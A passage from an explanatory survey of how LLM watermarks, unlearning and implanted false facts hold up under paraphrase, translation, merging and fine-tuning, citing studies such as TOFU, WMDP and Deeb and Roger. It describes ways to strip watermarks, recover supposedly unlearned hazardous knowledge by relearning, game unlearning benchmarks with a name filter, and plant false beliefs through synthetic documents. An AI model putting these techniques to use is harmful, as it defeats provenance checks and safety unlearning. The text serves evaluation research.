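A second change can also repair damage from the first. Scharff and colleagues merged the model fine-tuned on German with the one fine-tuned on mathematics. With the special training, detection on German text was 17% in the German model and 40% in the mathematics model, but 72% in an equal merge of the two. Averaging probably weakened the effects of each fine-tuning while keeping the watermark that both models had started with. Without the special training, the merge reached only 26%, below the better of the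 two fine-tuned models. Tests of fine-tuning alone could not have predicted these results.

The researchers also looked for a test that takes less work than long chains of fine-tuning and merging. They proposed a single merge with the unwatermarked original, assuming that this is usually the harsher test. With one common merging formula, the single merge gave a lower detection rate than the chain in 93% of the settings they tried. With another formula, called TIES, the detection rate for the ordinary KGW watermark was 80% after the single merge but 32% after the chain, so a tester who relied on the single merge would have greatly overestimated the watermark's durability.

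### Paraphrase and fine-tuning on the same watermarks

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) tested changes to the text and to the weights together. Its watermark, also called OpenStamp, alters the last layer of a model, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. The altered layer favours different lists of tokens depending on the meaning of the text so far. The developer detects the watermark by measuring how much more likely a text is under the watermarked model than under the original. This requires running both models and works only if the original weights have never been public.

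The table shows true-positive rates on Llama-2-7B at a 1% false-positive rate. For the last two columns, Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned the watermarked models to follow instructions, then tested them on news-style text and on answers to instructions.

| Watermark | Untouched | 4-bit quantization | Paraphrased | Fine-tuned, news text | Fine-tuned, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 99.8% | 100% | 90.7% | 100% | 69.9% |
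| Unremovable | 99.4% | 99.4% | 72.4% | 96.5% | 70.7% |
| KGW Distilled | 98.6% | 97.6% | 60.2% | 95.2% | 9.0% |
| GaussMark | 84.6% | 85.4% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 30.1% |

A fixed benchmark would have worked well for choosing among these watermarks. Their order on untouched text is the same after quantization, paraphrase and fine-tuning, and differs only in the last column. Two rankings of four watermarks will match by chance once in 24 times, so the agreement is modest support for Hardt's view of rankings.

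A developer still couldn't tell from the order whether a watermark is good enough. KGW Distilled looks durable after fine-tuning when tested on news text, but its detection rate on answers to instructions is 9%. That rate matters more to most users, because people fine-tune models on instructions to get such answers. It is also uncertain, since it varied widely between the three runs.

Fine-tuning on web text was again harder to survive. All four watermarks in Llama-2-7B became less detectable over 2,500 steps of the lighter form of fine-tuning, though OpenStamp remained the most detectable. On Mistral-7B, OpenStamp had a smaller lead after paraphrase, scoring 79% to Unremovable's 72%.

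### Results that carry over

Some of the agreement between families probably comes from the strength of the initial signal. A watermark that starts with a high score can lose more of it before reaching the detection threshold, whatever causes the loss. When Schäfer and colleagues raised DEW's strength, its detection rate rose from 35% to 54% after paraphrase, from 44% to 52% in German and from 24% to 30% in French. But the text got worse, and a language model comparing pairs of texts preferred the unwatermarked version more often than before.

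Strength may also explain why GaussMark was last in four of the five columns of Bakshi and colleagues' results but best after fine-tuning on web text in Gloaguen and colleagues' results. It started at 85% in the first study and 99% in the second, and Bakshi and colleagues say it is hard to choose good settings for it. To compare durability fairly, researchers should therefore first adjust all the watermarks to affect text quality by a similar amount. Otherwise a watermark may do best on every family of transformations because its developers accepted worse text.

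A watermark's design matters more when a transformation destroys the specific feature the watermark depends on. ATW scored perfectly on unmodified text but failed when the text was translated into German, and Unremovable survived merging but not fine-tuning. Quantization and pruning gave nearly the same results for every watermark tested on both, so a tester with a small budget can probably skip one of them. But the tester can't substitute paraphrase for translation, or merging for fine-tuning.

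These tests of rewriting and weight changes used models with at most 8 billion parameters and applied only a few families of transformations to most of the watermarks. To claim that a watermark survives "ordinary use", a developer would need to test it directly against translation and fine-tuning, on the kind of text users will produce.

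## Whether changing the input is enough: removing and implanting knowledge

Unlearning, unlike watermarking, is supposed to leave no signal for a detector to find, so testers usually ask the model about the deleted fact and check that it gets the answer wrong. A wrong answer could mean that the model no longer holds the fact, or that it still holds the fact but has learned not to give it. The difference matters once a company releases the weights, because further training may bring a hidden fact back.

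### How unlearning works

Most unlearning methods train the model a little more to counteract its earlier training. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) sort twelve such methods into three groups. One group makes the model less likely to produce the unwanted text, another disrupts the model's internal activity when it reads such text, and the third teaches the model to refuse.

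Methods in the first group raise the *loss*, a number that training normally lowers. The loss on a text is high when the model gives the text's actual words low probabilities. It has no upper limit, so a model trained only to raise it eventually stops producing sensible text. *Gradient difference* therefore adds ordinary training on text that the model should keep. It minimises

$$-\,\ell_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{retain}},$$

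where $\ell_{\text{forget}}$ is the loss on the unwanted text, $\ell_{\text{retain}}$ is the loss on the text to keep, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. *Negative preference optimization*, or NPO, limits the damage in another way. If the original model gave an unwanted answer the probability $p_0$ and the current model gives it $p$, NPO minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

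where $\beta$ is a positive setting. This expression approaches zero as $p$ shrinks, so the training has little further effect once the answer has become much less likely than it was.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning*, or RMU, belongs to the second group. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. RMU picks a layer and a random list of numbers $u$. For unwanted text $x$, it then minimises the squared distance

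$$\lVert h(x) - c\,u \rVert^2,$$

where $h(x)$ is what the layer produces and $c$ is a scaling factor. A second term keeps the layer's output for ordinary text close to what it was. The later layers then receive noise whenever the unwanted topic comes up, and the model can't answer.

The gradient difference and NPO formulas depend only on the model's output, and the RMU formula depends on the activity of a few layers. None of them measures whether the fact is still in the weights, so training can score well on any of them and still leave the fact in the network.

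### A benchmark of invented authors

TOFU, one of the most popular unlearning benchmarks, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, 20 for each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have read about them anywhere else, so researchers can compare it with a second model trained only on the remaining authors. A good score on TOFU is meant to show that the unlearned model behaves like this second model, knowing nothing about the deleted authors but still answering questions about the others.

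Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, showed that a few lines of code can get a nearly perfect score without any unlearning. Their filter searches each question and answer for the name of a deleted author and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with a refusal. It caught every question when 1% or 5% of the authors were to be deleted, and 99.7% when 10% were, missing a question that gave only an author's last name. It never blocked an answer about the other authors. Such a filter may be a sensible safeguard for a company that runs its own chatbot, but it does nothing for a company that releases the weights, because users can leave it out.

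Thaker and colleagues also joined pairs of TOFU questions, one about a deleted author and one about an author the model should remember. A model that had never seen the deleted author made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. A model trained to prefer refusals refused both, although it could answer the second when asked it alone. ECO, which uses a separate classifier to recognise forbidden questions, did not flag the pair, and the model named the deleted author.

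Thaker and colleagues found a similar weakness with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security. Developers who use WMDP also check that the model can still answer harmless exam questions. The researchers replaced one wrong option in each harmless question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the texts to be unlearned. The original model generally did slightly better, probably because the new option was easy to rule out. After unlearning with RMU, the same change lowered accuracy by about 28 points, to little better than guessing. RMU seems to have made the model fail when certain words appear, rather than removing what it knew about them.

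These changes are much milder than the searches for failures described earlier, since all the questions are in ordinary English and on the benchmark's own topics. The filter example shows that a method can score high without unlearning anything, but the examples don't show that every high-scoring method fails this way. Gradient ascent, which only raises the loss, gave about equally good answers to single and paired questions, though its answers to single questions were worse than those of the other two methods.

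### Rewording the questions

Many benchmarks score answers with ROUGE, which counts how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) show in *Unlearning That Lasts* that this can score a wrong answer above a correct one. If the reference is "The capital of France is Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83 and "Of France, Paris is the capital" scores 0.17. They replaced ROUGE with a language model that is given the correct answer and used to judge whether the reply matches it. Its judgments agreed closely with those of six human raters.

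They also wrote 100 questions about five historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. The answers are names, dates and places that are hard to guess. Three small language models wrote 15 paraphrases of each question, and the tested model was asked each paraphrase twice, once alone and once after three solved questions on other topics. A fact counted as forgotten only if the model answered all the prompts wrong. This is the "any" score described earlier, which suits a claim that a fact is gone.

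Compared with asking each question once, this test raised the share of facts that a model could still recall by up to 43 points, with the largest rise for RMU. But the share also rose from about 45% to 76% for the original model, which had not unlearned anything. A model that gets about 30 chances at each question will answer more questions correctly, so part of the rise after unlearning comes from the extra chances. On RWKU, an existing benchmark about famous people, the rise was 17 points for the original model and between 6 and 28 points after unlearning. The size of the rise is therefore a poor measure of how much an unlearning method had been overrated.

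The new scoring hardly changed which methods looked best. Singh and colleagues ranked six methods on RWKU by ROUGE and by their own test. On one type of question, the top two methods changed places, and on the other, two methods tied for third were no longer tied. This again fits Hardt's view of rankings, but the ROUGE scores themselves were very misleading. Gradient difference scored 1.6 out of 100 on ROUGE, which suggests almost complete forgetting, but the model could still produce 22% of the facts.

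Developers can respond by including paraphrases in the unlearning. When Singh and colleagues trained on five paraphrases of each historical question and tested on others, gradient difference reduced the share of recalled facts to 2%, and their own method, JensUn, reduced it to zero in every wording tested. But JensUn trains the model to reply "No idea" to the unwanted questions, so a score of zero doesn't show whether the model has lost the facts or only learned to refuse.

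### Asking in another language

Translation changes the question more than paraphrase does. Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, translated TOFU into nine languages and fine-tuned Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model, on all ten versions. They then made it unlearn two authors in one language and asked about them in every language. Their main measure is

$$P(a \mid q)^{1/n},$$

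where $P(a \mid q)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer $a$ to question $q$, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer. It is an average probability per token, so long and short answers are comparable. The table shows the results of unlearning in English with gradient difference. The last column is for a model that never saw the two authors.

| Language of the question | Before unlearning | After unlearning in English | Never taught |
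|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Japanese | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.31 |

Testing only in English would have suggested complete success, but the Hindi answers remained far more likely than in a model that had never learned them. The Hindi figure has to be compared with the last column, where even a model with no knowledge of the authors scores 0.31. The measure also makes the change in Hindi look smaller than it is. For a 20-token answer, an average of 0.98 per token means a 67% chance of producing the whole answer word for word, and 0.86 means about 5%. Unlearning in English therefore had some effect in Hindi.

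In English, the unlearned model assigns almost no probability to the correct answers, while a model never trained on the authors assigns them an average of 0.09 per token. This suggests that the unlearning training suppressed the answers instead of returning the model to its state before it learned them.

Poor translation probably doesn't explain the differences between languages. Farashah and colleagues used Google's translation service and had native speakers check 100 items per language. The speakers found the meaning accurate and suggested only small changes of style. The scores before unlearning are even better evidence, because the model gave the right answers a high probability in every language on the same questions.

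A more serious limitation is that the model had learned the facts separately in each language. It may have held ten partly independent copies, of which unlearning in English removed only one. A model that had learned a fact from English text alone might lose it more evenly across languages. The test also covers only two authors and 40 questions. But Lizzo and Heck also found that most methods fail in languages other than the one used for unlearning.

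The other two methods that Farashah and colleagues tried produced a similar pattern. With NPO, which was gentler, the scores after unlearning in English were 0.25 in English, 0.68 in French and 0.96 in Hindi. Similarity in grammar was the best predictor of how far unlearning spread between two languages, but its correlation with the spread was only 0.35 to 0.40, so it accounts for at most 16% of the variation. That is too little for a tester to rely on when deciding which languages to skip.

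Unlearning spread much better across languages when it aimed to stop the model from choosing stereotypes in multiple-choice questions. Farashah and colleagues trained the model in English to choose "Unknown" instead, and it then chose fewer stereotypes in all the languages. The model may have learned a general habit of picking that option, which it could apply in any language but which would not help it unlearn a specific fact about an author.

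### Fine-tuning on related and unrelated data

*Relearning* is further training that brings unlearned knowledge back. Fan and colleagues compared fine-tuning on the texts that the model had unlearned with fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. The table shows the percentage of WMDP questions that Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, answered correctly. Guessing would get 25%, and lower figures mean better unlearning.

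| Change after unlearning | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 32% |
| Quantization | 36% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning on film reviews | 53% | 36% |
| Fine-tuning on school mathematics | 60% | 32% |
| Fine-tuning on sentence logic | 70% | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on the unlearned texts | 69% | 79% |

NPO held up slightly better than RMU when fine-tuning used the unlearned texts and much worse when it used anything else. Which method a tester preferred would therefore have depended on whether they tried only relearning or only unrelated tasks. As with watermarks, surviving one kind of fine-tuning doesn't predict surviving another.

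The table can't show which kind of fine-tuning is more harmful in general, because the amount of training differs. Fan and colleagues trained for 100 steps of four examples on the unlearned texts, and for 250 steps of 32 examples on the unrelated tasks. NPO and RMU can still be compared fairly within each row.

NPO probably did poorly with unrelated tasks because it had badly damaged the model, which solved none of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 90% after RMU. On another model, Fan and colleagues found that NPO made all four answer options about equally unlikely, and that the model produced strings of nonsense when writing freely. Some of what looked like forgetting was therefore a general inability to answer. Training on almost any task may restore the ability to answer, making the dangerous knowledge usable again. Fan and colleagues recommend testing what a model writes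 as well as which option it picks.

Quantization did no harm in this experiment, but on a benchmark that tests knowledge of certain books, storing the weights with four bits raised the score for unlearned content after NPO from 2 to 30. Even for one method, whether a change to the weights undoes the unlearning can depend on the benchmark.

Singh and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their historical facts. They fine-tuned the unlearned models for 600 steps on 200 general questions about subjects such as geography and sports, none of which concerned the deleted facts. They also tried questions about related events that the model was supposed to remember. The figures show the share of deleted facts that a model produced in at least one wording.

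| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated questions | After related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, trained twice as long | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The first row is the clearest evidence that changing the input isn't enough. Gradient difference passed a demanding paraphrase test, with about 30 prompts for each fact, but training on unrelated questions then brought back half of the facts. The original model could produce 76% of the facts, so about two-thirds of what it had known returned. RMU resisted unrelated training well, as it did in Fan and colleagues' experiment with different models and facts.

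### Hidden knowledge or new knowledge

If a model that has learned to say "No idea" about the Salem witch trials and a model that never learned about them both fail every question, rewording the questions can't tell them apart. Further training can, because a little of it may be enough to undo the first model's habit of refusing, but it can't recover facts the second model never learned.

Looking inside the model is not yet a good substitute. Testers can train a *probe*, a simple program meant to read a fact from the model's internal activity. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) report that probes find little in models treated with RMU, although well-chosen prompts can still get the knowledge out.

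Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness, because it can add knowledge to the model. When Fan and colleagues trained models on the unlearned biology texts, the rise to 69% or 79% may have come from hidden knowledge, from what the models had just read, or from both. Some researchers count how many training steps a model needs to recover, but this settles the question only if they know how many steps a model without the knowledge would need.

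Deeb and Roger solve this by training on some facts and testing on others. They start from a strict definition of removal. If a fact had been different, the weights after unlearning should be no different, apart from chance. In symbols,

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the answer to a question, $\theta$ is the weights of the trained model, $U$ is the unlearning method, and $I$ is the *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a method had really removed this date, nobody could tell from the weights whether the model had once learned 1948 or 1949.

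Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large network, so Deeb and Roger test for it indirectly. They collect facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and make the model unlearn all of them. They then retrain it on four-fifths of the facts (628) and test it on the remaining 157. The retraining can't teach the model the tested facts, but if unlearning only taught it to avoid such questions, undoing that avoidance for some facts should undo it for the rest.

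They tried this on Llama 3 8B with three methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They compared each unlearned model with the original model after the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-out facts}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the held-out facts}}.$$

For facts that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, so most of the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed. The test sets for these facts included the years of events, exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. On the set of years, most of the knowledge could still be recovered even when RMU was so strong that it ruined the model's other abilities.

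The recovery rate is never close to zero because the questions are multiple choice. If the original model gets 60% right and a model without any knowledge gets 25% right by guessing, the recovery rate is 42% even if every fact is gone. A recovery rate of 88% is far above what guessing could produce.

Two control experiments make the method more convincing. The first tests whether retraining itself teaches the held-out facts. Deeb and Roger made up random birthdays for random names and retrained a model that had not been trained on any of them before. Its accuracy on the held-out birthdays was at most 31%, not much above guessing.

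The second control checks that the test can detect knowledge that is certainly there. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers and ran the unlearning on the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays the model was supposed to forget and was 82% on those it was supposed to keep. After retraining on some of the supposedly forgotten birthdays, the model got 83% of the rest of that group right.

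The result was different when a model had learned the birthdays through fine-tuning and then went through ordinary unlearning. The recovery rate was still high with RMU, but below 35% with the other two methods. That is close to what a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would get, if the original model knew nearly all of them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. They tried only one set of such facts, but the finding suggests that a method could delete the facts about invented people that TOFU teaches by fine-tuning, yet only hide what a model learned in its original training.

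A low recovery rate doesn't prove that a fact is gone. If a method hid every fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. The result also depends on how well the tester trains the model. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, which set how far each step changes the weights, and kept the best result. They needed a longer search to recover knowledge from a model designed to resist fine-tuning. This test doesn't work for skills such as programming, because practice on some programming tasks teaches a model to do others.

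Singh and colleagues used the same idea to test JensUn. They retrained the model on the deleted questions about two of their five events and asked about the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions after 200 steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. This is good evidence that JensUn does more than teach a refusal that a little training can undo. The evidence would be stronger with a control like Deeb and Roger's second one, to show that retraining on one event can uncover hidden answers about another.

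### Implanting a false fact

Researchers who implant a fact face the same problem in reverse. The model gives the new answer, but the old one may still be in the weights. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply three methods implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. The simplest is a prompt that tells the model the false fact is true. The second is AlphaEdit, the editing method from the start of this reference. The third, *synthetic document finetuning*, trains the model on 40,000 invented news articles, textbook pages and other texts that treat the false fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

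They first tested generality, meaning whether the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. One false fact was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write software for an oven, describe safety rules for a bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. Another language model judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one, and left out unclear cases. Prompting and synthetic documents did well on most facts, but AlphaEdit did badly.

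AlphaEdit's failure is striking after its high English score on CounterFact, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. AlphaEdit changes one short statement at a time, and Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant whole stories with background and consequences, so they had to split each story into single sentences.

Prompting's success shows the limits of the generality test. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the true fact must still be in them, yet the model used the false one in tasks several steps removed from it. The second group of tests challenged the false fact. Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find errors in a text based on the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often reverted to the true fact. Models trained on synthetic documents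 mostly kept to the false one and sometimes argued for it against the other model.

These tests vary only the input, but they still separated a shallow change from a deeper one because testers can recognise the true fact when it appears in an answer. With unlearning, testers cannot tell from a failed attempt to bring out a fact whether the fact is hidden or absent.

Giving the model more time to think made little difference. Slocum and colleagues let Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, use up to about 1,200 tokens to examine the fact for contradictions, but its answers did not consistently move towards the truth. That budget is short by current standards, and a stronger model might notice more contradictions.

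The third test measures models' internal activity. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones on general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted facts. In models that had been prompted, and in models trained on synthetic documents, the probe mostly classed the false fact as true and the real one as false. But prompted models abandon the false fact under pressure, so passing this probe is weak evidence of a deep change.

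They therefore built a harder test in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 true facts that the model already knew. They trained a new probe to tell the false facts from the true ones using 59 of the 60, then tested it on the remaining one. Like Deeb and Roger's test, this holds back facts so that the probe can't succeed by memorising them. The implanted true facts make it harder for the probe to succeed just by recognising which facts came from synthetic documents.

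How well synthetic documents work depends on how plausible the false fact is. The table shows the four groups that Slocum and colleagues used.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result with synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Passes under pressure; the harder probe misses every fact |
| Conceivable earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Passes under pressure; the harder probe misses three of five |
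| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly passes under pressure; the harder probe detects it |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often fails under pressure; the harder probe detects it |

The boundary therefore depends on the test. It lies near the obvious falsehoods under pressure, and among the conceivable events for the harder probe. A single fact can also pass one test and fail another. For example, the model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

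The first row provides the least evidence about the method, because the original model often accepted these claims before the method was applied. Nothing in its training data contradicted them. The conceivable earlier events are a better test, since the training data included the truth about them. The harder probe's test covered only five such facts, so the three misses give only a rough idea of where the boundary lies.

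Detection by the harder probe doesn't prove that the true fact survives either. The synthetic documents contain more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe partly picks up on this. A more direct check, based on Deeb and Roger's method, would be to implant many unrelated false facts, train the model on the truth about some of them, and see whether the truth about the others comes back. A model that had never learned those truths would serve as the control.
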